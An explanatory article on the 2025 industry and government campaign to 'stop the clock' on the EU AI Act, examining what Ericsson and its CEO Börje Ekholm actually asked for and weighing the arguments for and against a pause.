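# Börje Ekholm, Ericsson and the 2025 campaign to pause the EU AI Act

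## What "stopping the clock" on the AI Act meant

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties apply later, in stages. In the summer of 2025, a few weeks before one of those stages, companies, trade bodies and some governments asked the EU to postpone the duties that did not yet apply. They called this "stopping the clock". According to press reports, the business leaders who supported it included Börje Ekholm, chief executive of the Swedish telecoms manufacturer Ericsson until 30 September 2026.

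The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) created one set of rules where the EU might have had 27 different national laws. Its recitals list several aims, including a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation. Much of the 2025 dispute was about whether the Act's timetable served both protection and innovation.

The Act regulates AI systems more or less strictly depending on what they are for. It bans a few practices outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Among the systems it allows, high-risk ones carry the heaviest duties. Their providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and check conformity before sale. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and the running of critical infrastructure. It can also be high-risk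 because it is a safety component of a product already regulated under the EU laws listed in Annex I, which cover machinery, medical devices and radio equipment, among other things.

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and include the large language models behind chatbots. Their providers must draw up technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and summarise the content used for training. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, test them against hostile use and report serious incidents, as Reuters explained in *Will the EU delay enforcing its AI Act?* (2025).

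### The timetable in June 2025

Article 113 of the Act sets the dates. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the original wording in *Article 113*, and that wording matches the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* as it stood before the later amendments.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices; the duty of AI literacy, meaning that staff who work with AI must understand it well enough |
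| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models; governance bodies; most rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III; transparency rules; the Commission's powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in products regulated under Annex I |

By June 2025 the bans already applied, so the argument was about the three later dates. Amendments passed in 2026 moved some of those dates, and the European Commission's current timeline runs to August 2028.

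Providers of general-purpose models had new legal duties from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for breaches before August 2026. Article 113 brought in the chapter on penalties on 2 August 2025 "with the exception of Article 101", which lets the Commission fine these providers.

### Late standards and a late code

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are broad. For example, a system must be suitably accurate and robust, but the Act does not specify how accurate or by what test. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are meant to supply these details. A product that meets them is presumed to comply with the Act. A company can comply without following the standards, but it then has to work out for itself what is enough and persuade an authority that it is right.

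In mid-2025 the standards were not ready, and the Commission gave no clear account of when they would be. At the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), a journalist said that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had told an interviewer that week that they would be ready the following month. The journalist called this incorrect and said they would be finished in summer 2026. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, did not contradict Virkkunen, but said that the Commission did not develop the standards itself and that he had no exact timeline for them. On the journalist's estimate, companies would have received the standards at about the time the duties for Annex III systems were due to apply. Isabelle Roccia of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, was a little more hopeful, estimating in *A view from Brussels*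 that companies would have at best a year to learn what compliance looked like and bring their supply chains into line.

The code of practice serves a similar purpose for general-purpose models. It is a voluntary document that shows providers how to meet their duties, and more than a thousand stakeholders helped draft it, according to Regnier. Recital 179 of the Act, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives 2 May 2025 as the date by which codes should be ready, so that providers could demonstrate compliance on time. That would have left them three months before their duties applied, but at the start of July, with four weeks to go, there was still no code.

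The late code affected developers of general-purpose models, whose duties began in August 2025, while the late standards affected makers of high-risk systems, whose duties were due to start a year or two later. Missing standards are therefore a poor reason to postpone the August 2025 duties, and a missing code is no reason to postpone the duties on high-risk systems such as recruitment software. Many of the appeals that summer did not distinguish between the two delays.

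### Four demands under one slogan

In the strict sense, "stopping the clock" means postponing by law the dates on which enacted duties begin to apply, without changing the duties. The phrase came from the EU's sustainability rules. In February 2025 the Commission proposed a simplification package, Omnibus I, which included a short directive that only postponed the dates for corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence. Parliament and the Council passed the directive in April. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard wrote in *EU AI Act facing an uncertain future* (2025) that such a measure for the AI Act would give businesses more time and probably more guidance, but was unlikely to bring lasting change for those who found the legislation too prescriptive.

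A postponement delays a company's duty to comply, whereas a grace period leaves the duty in force from its original date and delays only enforcement. The AI Act included a grace period from the start. According to the European Commission page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, providers of the most advanced models must comply from August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers begin only in August 2026.

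Other critics wanted simpler duties, whenever they took effect. The Polish government, which held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2025, collected such complaints in the Council's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025). One concerned software that allocates tasks to workers. According to the presidency, the directive on platform work requires an assessment every two years after the software is in use, while the AI Act requires one every year in advance. The proposed remedy was to align the two cycles, which would change what companies must do with or without a delay.

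The last demand, to exempt some products from most of the Act, also has a precedent in the law. Section B of Annex I lists EU legislation on vehicles, aircraft, trains and ships, and only a handful of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in those products. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) restates this rule. Makers of these products mainly have to follow the laws of their own sector. Manufacturers that want the same treatment are asking for a permanent exemption, which a two-year postponement would not give them.

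Public statements did not always keep these demands separate. In June 2025 the press reported that the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, was calling for a pause, but the letter he sent to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen in July asked for a grace period, according to MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025). The trade body CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to "pause and simplify". When Regnier rejected the campaign's demands on 4 July, he ruled out a stop-the-clock, a grace period and a pause separately, and in the same answer pointed to a simplification package due later in the year.

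### Who could stop the clock

The Commission could not stop the clock alone, because the dates are set in Article 113 of the regulation, which Parliament and Council adopted under the ordinary legislative procedure. Changing them requires the same procedure, in which the Commission makes a proposal and the elected Parliament and the member states' ministers in the Council must then agree on the same text.

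Kai Zenner, head of staff to the German MEP Axel Voss, told Caitlin Andrews of the IAPP that changing a word or two around the dates would be faster than making substantial revisions (*Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*). He also found it hard to predict what Parliament would support and described the Commission as "heavily divided". A proposal to move the dates would have let Parliament and the Council table amendments on anything else in the Act, which is one reason even officials who sympathised with industry could hesitate to make one.

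There was also little time. The sustainability postponement took about seven weeks from proposal to adoption, which was quick by EU standards. At the start of June 2025, the general-purpose duties were about eight weeks away. Postponing them was just about feasible if the Commission made a proposal almost at once, but it had none ready. The amendments that eventually changed the timetable came with many other changes and took much longer. The Commission proposed them in November 2025, Parliament settled its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council took its decision on 29 June (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026).

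Even without new legislation, regulators can be lenient. Eduardo Ustaran, a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells, reminded Andrews of the two "Schrems" judgments, in which the EU's Court of Justice struck down the arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Data protection authorities then gave companies some time to adjust. Companies are still legally bound to comply during such a period, however, and have no right to rely on leniency. Ustaran advised them to keep working towards compliance.

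### How a pause became a live option

The idea reached the Council through the Polish presidency's work on simplification. On 10 April 2025 the presidency held a round table with Commission officials and business groups. It named thirteen participating bodies, all industry associations or alliances, including BusinessEurope, DigitalEurope and the telecoms association Connect Europe. Its note of 2 June listed stakeholders' ideas, including reusing the Omnibus I mechanism for technology law wherever "compliance tools like standards are not available". The note gave the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, as examples. The presidency offered the list "for further analysis", not as a government proposal.

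EU telecoms ministers discussed stopping the clock in Luxembourg on Friday 6 June. Andrews and others date the discussion to 5 June, but the Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2025) show that Thursday's session covered transport and the telecoms ministers met the next day. Poland's secretary of state for digital affairs, Dariusz Standerski, argued for stopping the clock on certain parts of the Act, as Agence Europe reported in *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*. Czechia's deputy minister, Jan Kavalírek, went further and suggested postponing by two years every part of the Act that did not yet apply. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, backed simplification but distanced himself from the slogan, saying, "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks."

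Virkkunen made the most important intervention. She told the ministers that if standards and guidelines were not ready in time, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the ...". She added that the debate had created uncertainty and made companies less willing to engage with the process. The Reuters journalists Mukherjee and Foo reported that when members of Parliament asked her the same month about a temporary halt to enforcement, she replied that the Commission was implementing the Act. The ministers made no decision. The Polish report was an item under "any other business", and the minutes record only that the Council took note of it.

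On Monday 23 June, Kristersson appeared before the EU committee of the Swedish parliament to prepare for that week's summit. According to the transcript in the Riksdag's *Europeiska rådet* (2025), he said the AI Act was to enter into force without common standards, which he called an example of confusing EU rules. He warned that Europe risked falling further behind in technology and that new products might not reach the European market. The Act had already been in force for almost eleven months, though its main duties did not yet apply. His opening statement did not contain the word "pause", but two days later his office confirmed to Privacy Daily, for *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure*, that he would raise a pause in implementation with the other leaders. The newsletter described him as the first head of government to call for one.

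It is less certain what the prime minister said behind closed doors. Sweden's EU minister, Jessica Rosencrantz, reported back to the committee on 30 June that he had raised the AI rules and the need to get common standards in place, according to a second transcript in the Riksdag's records. He had made the same complaint a week earlier, and it could support a postponement, a grace period or simply faster work on the standards.

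CCIA Europe, the European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, timed its public appeal for the first day of the summit, 26 June. Its members include Alphabet, Apple and Meta. It had already written to the Commission on 5 June to say that the August deadline left too little time. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) asked heads of state and government to instruct the Commission to postpone implementation "until all missing elements are in place", a condition with no end date. It warned that a rushed start would endanger the €3.4 trillion that the Commission expected AI to add to the EU economy by 2030. The association treated the missing guidance for general-purpose models and the missing standards as if they delayed the same duties, and it did not mention that the Commission would have no power to enforce the August rules for more than a year. A week later, 45 European companies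 published their own open letter asking for a two-year delay, the same length as Czechia's.

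## What Ekholm and Ericsson asked for

Börje Ekholm's criticism of European regulation is well documented, but searches in English and Swedish found no statement by him from June to August 2025 asking the EU to pause the AI Act. He may have made one on LinkedIn or in a Swedish newspaper behind a paywall. Without it, the date and wording of his demand are unknown, as is whether he wanted to delay the duties on general-purpose AI models, the duties on high-risk systems, or both.

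Press coverage from the time also leaves unclear what Ekholm and Ericsson asked for. Reuters' 3 July 2025 account of who wanted a delay named the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML, the French AI developer Mistral and the Swedish prime minister, but neither Ekholm nor Ericsson. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* reports that the open letter from 45 companies covered both general-purpose and high-risk AI, but the letter is not a statement by Ekholm.

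The evidence for his position therefore has to come from other sources. Ekholm signed two joint appeals, in 2024 and 2026, and spoke to journalists several times. Ericsson also commented on AI rules in three filings to the Swedish government. Its clearest request in them was to exempt AI that other EU law already covers.

### Ekholm's remarks and joint appeals

Ekholm was complaining about EU rules before the AI Act entered into force. *The CEO of one of Sweden’s biggest companies thinks regulation is decimating Europe’s competitiveness* (Prakash, 2024) reported in April 2024 that Ekholm thought regulation would leave Europe with "no industry left". He was talking about regulation in general.

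Ekholm also had a formal role in Swedish AI policy. The government appointed an AI Commission, AI-Kommissionen, in December 2023. At its first meeting, the commission named him to a high-level expert group of seven. The other members included the chief executive of the truck maker Volvo and the heads of the Swedish tax and social insurance agencies. His membership is not evidence that he influenced Kristersson's later call for a pause.

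On 19 September 2024 Ekholm signed an open letter coordinated by Meta. More than 40 executives and researchers signed it, including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Spotify's Daniel Ek, according to Mobile World Live. In the letter, reproduced in Ericsson's *Open letter* (2024), the signatories feared that Europe would miss out on open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and multimodal models, which work across text, images and speech. They blamed data protection authorities, whose interventions they said had created "huge uncertainty" about which data developers could use for training. They wanted "harmonised, consistent, quick and clear decisions" that would let developers train AI on European data.

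The signatories complained about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, and did not mention the AI Act. Some of the press still linked the letter to the Act, as Capacity Media did in *Meta, Ericsson, SAP warn EU AI Act may hinder innovation and competitiveness*. The GDPR had applied since 2018, so postponing the AI Act would not have met the signatories' demand. Meta had a direct interest in the matter. Capacity Media reported that the company had shelved a plan to train AI on its European users' data and held back some multimodal models from European products.

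Four weeks later, Ekholm swore in the daily Svenska Dagbladet and said that the work could go to America or India instead. Fredrik Sand, a policy expert at the Swedish technology industry's trade association, TechSverige, discussed the remark in *The warnings about AI are also about competitiveness* (2024). He explained that Ekholm meant the development of Ericsson's AI systems. Sand also linked the warning to the AI Act and advised the government to listen. As Sand relayed it, Ekholm was warning about investment and did not ask for a delay.

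Moving development abroad would not in itself free Ericsson from the Act, which applies to AI systems sold in the EU wherever they are developed. But Sweden has a lot to lose if Ericsson invests elsewhere. In a filing to the finance ministry on 4 June 2025, Ericsson said it spent nearly 46 billion kronor a year on research and development and had just over 8,000 staff doing this work in Sweden.

In 2026 Ekholm gave a different reason for Europe's weakness in AI. He told Bloomberg at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona that Europe risked falling behind unless it developed its networks faster, according to The Star's *Ericsson CEO says Europe is tech ‘museum’ and China ahead on AI* (2026). He said China had already built standalone 5G, which doesn't rely on older 4G equipment. He thought this put China in a very good position to develop uses for small language models. Ericsson sells 5G equipment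 and would profit if networks were built faster.

On 4 May 2026 several European media outlets published an article by Ekholm and the chief executives of Airbus, ASML, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. The seven had met Commission President Ursula von der Leyen in Brussels the week before. According to Ericsson's *European tech creators issue wake-up call on digital competitiveness* (2026), they wanted policymakers to put innovation ahead of regulation and complained of complex and often overlapping rules. They also asked for easier mergers and more private capital. Ericsson's summary of the article mentions neither the AI Act nor a delay, although Parliament and the Council were still working on amendments to postpone part of the Act. Ericsson had made a similar complaint about overlapping rules to the Swedish government, in more detail.

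### What Ericsson told the government in 2025

The Swedish government usually invites authorities, companies and associations to comment in writing before it takes a position on a large proposal. Ericsson submitted three replies, all while Ekholm was chief executive. They are formal statements by the company, not by Ekholm personally, but they are more precise than anything he told journalists.

The finance ministry had asked for comments on the AI Commission's roadmap for Sweden. Ericsson's reply, dated 4 June 2025, did not ask for a delay to the AI Act, which EU telecoms ministers discussed pausing two days later. Ericsson listed seven areas where the roadmap needed strengthening, beginning with digital infrastructure and standalone 5G. Under access to data, the company wrote that in the worst case the GDPR and AI legislation together made it illegal to train models on relevant data. It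 suggested that the government consider reviewing how Sweden applies the GDPR, and proposed a national "sandbox", a supervised test environment in which companies could train models under simplified data protection requirements.

Commissioner Henna Virkkunen visited Ericsson's head office on 30 May, a week before she raised a possible postponement with the ministers. Ericsson linked the visit to her preparations for the Digital Networks Act, a planned EU law on telecoms (Ericsson, 2025), so the timing is only weak evidence that the company lobbied her for a pause.

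Ericsson came closest to supporting a pause in its comments of 17 August 2025 to the foreign ministry on the European Commission's strategy for the single market. The company called the AI Act complex and broad. It warned that implementing the Act too early could hold back investment and the adoption of AI, because the risks and the interpretation of the rules were unclear. Supporters of a pause made the same argument about timing, but Ericsson did not propose a new date or a fixed period of delay.

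The August filing does not mention general-purpose models. The duties for providers of those models had begun to apply two weeks earlier, so a warning against early implementation made most sense for the high-risk duties, which did not yet apply.

Ericsson wanted the EU to use the coming digital omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws, to change the AI Act. Under a heading that warned against letting "sacred cows" block simplification, the company argued that the Act should not escape revision just because it was new. It said manufacturers did not know how the AI rules would fit with the laws that already governed their products, such as the Radio Equipment Directive, which covers the safety and performance of radio products. According to Ericsson, the overlap hurt industries in which Europe had an advantage, such as telecoms, machinery and medical technology. The company therefore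 asked the EU to exempt AI solutions from the Act where sector-specific laws already covered them.

Ericsson asked for complete removal from the Act's scope, which went further than the Act's special treatment of cars and aircraft. In the summary of the same filing, it asked only for the Act to be adapted to support existing sector law.

Ericsson also complained that long delays in producing standards, including delays under the AI Act, had hampered innovation and competitiveness. The Commission can write technical specifications itself when standards are missing, but Ericsson wanted to confine this power to exceptional cases because it feared damage to a system based on industry consensus and international standards. A company that sells the same equipment around the world has good reason to prefer international standards. But if the Commission rarely uses this power, manufacturers may have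 to wait longer for the details they say they need.

### The Radio Equipment Directive

Ericsson explained its concern about radio products more fully on 20 February 2026, in comments on a government inquiry into how Sweden should adapt its law to the AI Act. Ericsson (2026) largely agreed with the inquiry. It supported the Act's risk-based approach, saying that it is important to protect people's lives and health. It also backed the proposal to make the Swedish Post and Telecom Authority the main supervisor, and asked for an authority that would guide companies as well as inspect them. The Commission had by then proposed delaying part of the Act. Ericsson did not argue for or against the delay, and asked only that the Swedish rules take account of the final omnibus.

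Its main concern was that authorities would interpret "high-risk" too broadly. Under Article 6 of the Act as adopted in 2024, AI in regulated products is high-risk if it meets two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of the product, or the product itself, and the sector law must require an outside body to assess the product. The Act defines a safety component as a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property.

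Both conditions are open to dispute for radio equipment. The Radio Equipment Directive covers matters beyond physical safety, including cybersecurity and access to emergency services. If all of these count as safety functions, a radio product has many more safety components. For requirements such as cybersecurity, manufacturers may generally assess their own products if they fully follow harmonised standards, but must otherwise have an outside body assess them. Whether the AI in a product counts as high-risk could therefore depend partly on which standards exist and whether the manufacturer uses them.

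Ericsson wrote that since the Act's adoption it had seen attempts within the Commission to shift the interpretation in this direction. It named the departments DG CONNECT (digital policy) and DG GROW (industry and the single market). The company thought the directive's broader definitions of matters such as cybersecurity and emergency calls could redefine the scope of the AI Act, and it asked the Swedish government to watch for this. Ericsson cited no Commission document, so its filing is weak evidence of what the officials intended.

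### An AI function in a base station

Ericsson says that it uses AI to make networks more energy-efficient. In a hypothetical example, software in a base station (the radio equipment that connects phones to a mobile network) has learned when traffic is low and switches off part of the radio at night to save electricity.

The Radio Equipment Directive applies to the base station, so the software would be high-risk if it counted as a safety component and the directive required an outside body to assess the base station. The software's purpose is to save power, which is not a safety function. But if it misjudges demand and switches off too much, people nearby may be unable to call an ambulance. A regulator who counts emergency calls as part of the product's safety could therefore call the software a safety component.

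The software could also be high-risk because of where an operator uses it. Annex III covers AI systems that serve as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, and a national mobile network may well qualify. Ericsson argued that AI in a critical network is not automatically high-risk, and that not every disturbance in a mobile network is serious in the Act's sense. It wanted authorities to classify each function by its use, rather than a whole product or platform at once. Under that approach, the energy-saving software would probably not count as high-risk, while software that decides which calls get through when the network is overloaded would be more likely to.

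The two routes can conflict over software that only detects hackers. Under the Act's recitals, components of critical infrastructure intended solely for cybersecurity are not safety components, and Ericsson welcomed the Swedish inquiry's emphasis on this. But the Radio Equipment Directive also has cybersecurity requirements. If regulators treated cybersecurity as a safety function of the radio product, the same software could be high-risk under Annex I and exempt under Annex III.

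The duties on general-purpose models do not apply to any of these functions, because each does one narrow job. Ericsson also offers network assistants based on generative AI. If such an assistant runs on another company's model, that company has the model provider's duties. Ericsson would have those duties only if it placed its own general-purpose model on the market or substantially modified someone else's. This helps explain why Ericsson wrote far more about radio equipment than about general-purpose models. A broad definition of "safety component" could subject its main products, such as base stations, to the Act's heaviest duties.

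A two-year pause would have moved the start dates for the energy-saving software to August 2028 and August 2029. Ericsson would have had more time, and perhaps standards, but it would still not have known whether the software was high-risk. The exemption it requested would have settled that question under both annexes, but with some loss of protection. The Radio Equipment Directive dates from 2014 and sets no specific requirements for training data or human oversight. Their absence matters little for software that saves electricity, but more for software that decides which emergency calls get through.

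### The change of chief executive

In June 2026 Ericsson announced that Per Narvinger, the head of its networks business, would succeed Ekholm as CEO on 1 October, as Evertiq's *Börje Ekholm steps down as CEO of Ericsson* (2026) reported. Ekholm had led the company since the start of 2017 and remains an executive adviser until 15 June 2027, according to ICTbusiness' *Ekholm to Leave Ericsson CEO Position in September*. Narvinger has spent his whole career at Ericsson, which he joined in 1997. He ran its cloud software and services division before taking over networks in March 2025.

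Narvinger has kept Ericsson in the group of companies that Ekholm joined for the May article. On 2 December 2026 he signed an appeal for European leadership in technology and industry, published in the Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026). All seven companies behind the May article and BMW took part. Hannasdotter (2026) reported in *Kristersson och Ericssons vd skrev under AI-upprop i Paris* that the political signatories included Kristersson and the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The appeal sets out five industrial projects, and Sweden will host the next meeting.

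It is not clear from Narvinger's signature whether he also wants AI in radio equipment exempted from the AI Act, but he has a commercial reason to care. *Ericsson CEO bets on AI and in-house RAN chips* (Lee, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Narvinger was counting on AI to drive the next wave of demand for telecoms equipment, and that Ericsson was developing its own chips for the radio access network, the part of a mobile network that includes base stations.

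## The case for a pause and the objections to it

The best-known appeal for a pause was "Stop the Clock", an open letter published on 3 July 2025. Its organiser was the EU AI Champions Initiative, an alliance of companies led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst. The signatories asked the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" on the duties for general-purpose AI models, due to apply the following month, and those for high-risk systems, due in August 2026. This would give companies time to prepare and the EU time to simplify the rules. The signatories did not ask for repeal, and listed "regulatory guardrails" among Europe's advantages.

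The signatories included executives of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz, Mistral and TotalEnergies. Press counts varied. SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025) gave 44 companies, following the Financial Times, while RCR Wireless wrote of "fifty-odd" and printed a list of 50 organisations. Four of those 50 are associations or alliances, which explains part of the difference. The initiative's page now lists 58 names.

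Neither Ekholm nor anyone else from Ericsson is among the 58 signatories. Of the seven companies behind the joint article of May 2026, Airbus, ASML and Mistral signed the 2025 letter, but Ericsson, Nokia, SAP and Siemens did not. Some reports, including Kroet's *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, named Siemens, but the signatory was Siemens Energy, a separate company. According to Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*, Siemens chief executive Roland Busch refused to sign because he thought the proposal did not go far enough. He wanted the EU to revise the Act, which he said contradicted itself and overlapped with existing rules. A missing signature therefore does not show that a company was content with the law.

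Startups had published their own letter three days earlier. Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health technology company Kry, began drafting it after Prime Minister Kristersson's call for a pause, as Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) reported. Close to 30 founders, executives and investors signed, including Anton Osika of the Swedish software company Lovable. Julia Elf, who founded a new company with Schildt, told Sifted that large companies could afford lawyers and compliance staff but startups might not have the resources. She therefore thought enforcing the Act as it stood would concentrate the market in fewer companies.

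The two groups made broadly the same argument, and each step of it needs its own evidence. They said the documents explaining how to comply were late, and that without them companies could not know what the law required. They argued that this uncertainty discouraged companies from investing in AI and using it, and that a pause would fix this.

### Complying without standards

Few people disputed that the documents were late, even among opponents of a long delay. One such opponent, Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European standards committee for AI, acknowledged that the standards still needed a lot of work in *Don't abandon our values*, an opinion article he wrote with the parliamentary adviser Kai Zenner. In October 2025 the Danish digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, still considered a pause legitimate for this reason. She told Agence Europe that companies lacked the right guidelines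 and standards, and asked what the point was if they could not comply.

For general-purpose models, the complaint soon lost most of its force. The Commission issued guidelines in August 2025, and by mid-September most major developers had signed the code of practice. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank who wrote the EU's 2024 report on competitiveness, said in a speech on 16 September that the guidelines had clarified who was responsible for what (Draghi, 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*). A two-year postponement, lasting until August 2027, would have been much longer than the code's delay of a few months.

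Most signatories of the July letter would also have gained little from delaying the duties on general-purpose models. Mistral develops such models, but Carrefour and Lufthansa mainly buy AI. The Act requires model providers to give technical documentation to companies that build systems on their models. Postponing that duty could have made it harder for those companies to meet their own obligations.

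The standards for high-risk systems are a more serious matter. VinciWorks' *Growing pressure to delay EU AI Act as member states speak out* gives the usual reply, that companies can comply without them. This is legally correct, with an important exception for biometric systems such as facial recognition. Providers of these systems may assess them themselves if they apply harmonised standards, but generally need an outside body to do it if no standards exist.

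Complying without standards can be expensive. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must decide for itself how to measure accuracy, which groups of applicants to test and what error rate is acceptable, and then document those choices. If a standard published a year later prescribes a different test, the company may have to repeat much of the work to be presumed compliant. A large company can absorb that cost more easily than a startup with one product.

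Some evidence suggests that companies were unsure what to do. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The AI Act, one year on* reported that an official helpdesk had received more than 12,000 enquiries in six months. But few companies seem to have spent much time on compliance. In a survey of 15 practitioners, *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) found that 47% spent less than ten hours a month on obligations under laws such as the AI Act and the GDPR. Most of the work was manual, and the respondents expected it to grow substantially once the Act fully applied. Fifteen people are too few to represent European industry, but their answers suggest that most of the compliance work was still to come.

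The case for more time was fairly strong for high-risk systems, though not necessarily for two years. Zenner and Hallensleben opposed suspending the Act, but wrote that a few more months to prepare for the high-risk duties "might even be imperative". This concession is notable because Hallensleben chairs the committee responsible for the standards. If the standards arrived in summer 2026, as the journalist at the Commission's July briefing expected, a two-year delay would be much longer than the few months he and Zenner had in mind.

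### Uncertainty and investment

Businesses that struggled to understand their responsibilities under the AI Act planned to invest 28% less in AI over the next year than those that understood the rules, according to Amazon's *AI adoption outpaces early mobile phone uptake*. This is the figure most directly relevant to the investment argument. It comes from a 2025 survey by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, in which 68% of businesses struggled to understand their responsibilities. The consultancy Strand Partners carried out the survey in the EU, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, as Fortune's *Two-tier AI economy is emerging between startups and corporations* (2025) reported.

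The 28% gap does not show that the Act reduced investment. Companies that already use AI heavily are likely both to plan more investment and to have staff who understand the law, so the gap could exist even if the Act had deterred nobody. The survey also covered two countries outside the EU, where the Act mainly affects companies that sell into the EU or whose systems are used there. AWS also has an interest, since it sells the computing services that businesses use for AI, and it published the results together with a request that governments cut compliance costs.

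AWS's measure of AI use is also much broader than the official one. AWS reported that 42% of European businesses consistently used AI in 2024. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found 13.5% that year among enterprises with at least ten employees, and 20% in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*. The two surveys cover different populations and use different definitions, so the AWS percentages do not reliably describe European business in general.

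If a company has considered AI but does not use it, Eurostat also asks why. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, sets out the EU results.

| Reason for not using AI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of relevant expertise | 70.89% | 70.31% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 52.52% | 53.61% |
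| Concerns about data protection and privacy | 48.83% | 52.72% |
| AI not useful to the company | 20.68% | 17.79% |

More than half of these companies named unclear law, which supports the campaign's argument. But they made up only 11.1% of the enterprises covered, so legal uncertainty held back about 6% of the total. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) gives somewhat higher shares for bigger companies, 7.51% of medium-sized ones and 8.12% of large ones. Most companies in the survey had never considered AI, so their reasons are unknown. The question also covers all legal consequences, including those related to copyright and liability, not just the AI Act.

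A study of medical technology tests the investment argument more directly. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) compares regulatory approvals of AI-enabled medical devices, new patent filings and venture capital funding before and after the Act was announced. If uncertainty about future rules deters investors, the effect should appear before the rules apply. The study found no "statistically significant and sustained changes", as quoted by Il Sole 24 Ore. The newspaper presented this as a finding about access to the European market in general, but the study covers only healthcare. It may also have missed small effects, and it cannot show what companies will do once they have to pay for compliance.

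Individual companies' decisions are also hard to interpret. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) cites Meta's decision not to release an advanced model in the EU as an example of the uncertainty around the Act. But in the 2024 open letter that Meta coordinated, the signatories blamed data protection authorities instead.

In June 2025, Henna Virkkunen warned ministers that talk of a pause can create uncertainty of its own. A company that expects the deadline to move has good reason to delay hiring compliance staff, and one that has already hired them may regret it. By September, Virkkunen wanted to keep the original timeline, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. Aura Salla, a centre-right member of the European Parliament, thought a short delay might help but warned against constantly revising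 the law, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI Act pause should not hinder legal stability, EU lawmaker says*.

Some in industry wanted a firm decision more than they wanted a particular outcome. Tomasz Snażyk, head of the business association AI Chamber, said the EU should either impose the rules or stop the clock, because people wanted certainty. Dataconomy's *Why the EU's landmark AI Act might not go as planned* (2025) quoted him alongside Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of Parliament, who made nearly the opposite argument from the campaigners. She said that enforcing the Act would encourage companies to adopt AI, because they could trust that the systems on the market were safe and worked properly. That is plausible for a hospital or a bank buying software it cannot inspect, but like the campaigners, she was making a prediction about rules that did not yet apply.

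### What more time would achieve

Even if uncertainty holds back investment, a delay removes it only if someone uses the time to clarify the rules. Thibault Schrepel, a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, argued in *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, published in The Regulatory Review, that delay leaves the Act's design flaws in place. The drafters first classified AI by its use, then had to add separate rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. Schrepel expects technology to overtake the law again and considers the procedures for updating the Act too slow.

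He proposed that the EU collect data on the Act's effects and set thresholds in advance that would trigger a revision, such as a number of reported incidents or a level of compliance costs for small companies. Alison Harcourt, Claudio Radaelli and Philipp Trein also concluded that the EU's attempt to anticipate AI risks had made it hard to adapt the rules later, according to the University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*.

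The July signatories had a partial answer to Schrepel, since they wanted the two years for simplification as well as preparation. But if the EU is rewriting the rules during the pause, companies do not know which version to prepare for, which weakens the signatories' promise of certainty. VinciWorks reported that Poland's digital affairs secretary, Dariusz Standerski, favoured pausing parts of the Act but said that delaying deadlines alone was not the way and that a plan had to come first.

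Fredrik Erixon of the Brussels think tank ECIPE criticised the Act but also doubted that a pause would help. In *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, he accepted that a pause could give regulators time to write clearer guidance and give Europe a chance to show investors that it was a good place to develop AI. He thought one or two years was too short for either, given how far behind Europe was. His "hunch" was that delaying or changing the AI Act alone would have little economic effect, because the GDPR, the Data Act and other laws affect the same companies. He wanted the EU to review all these laws together.

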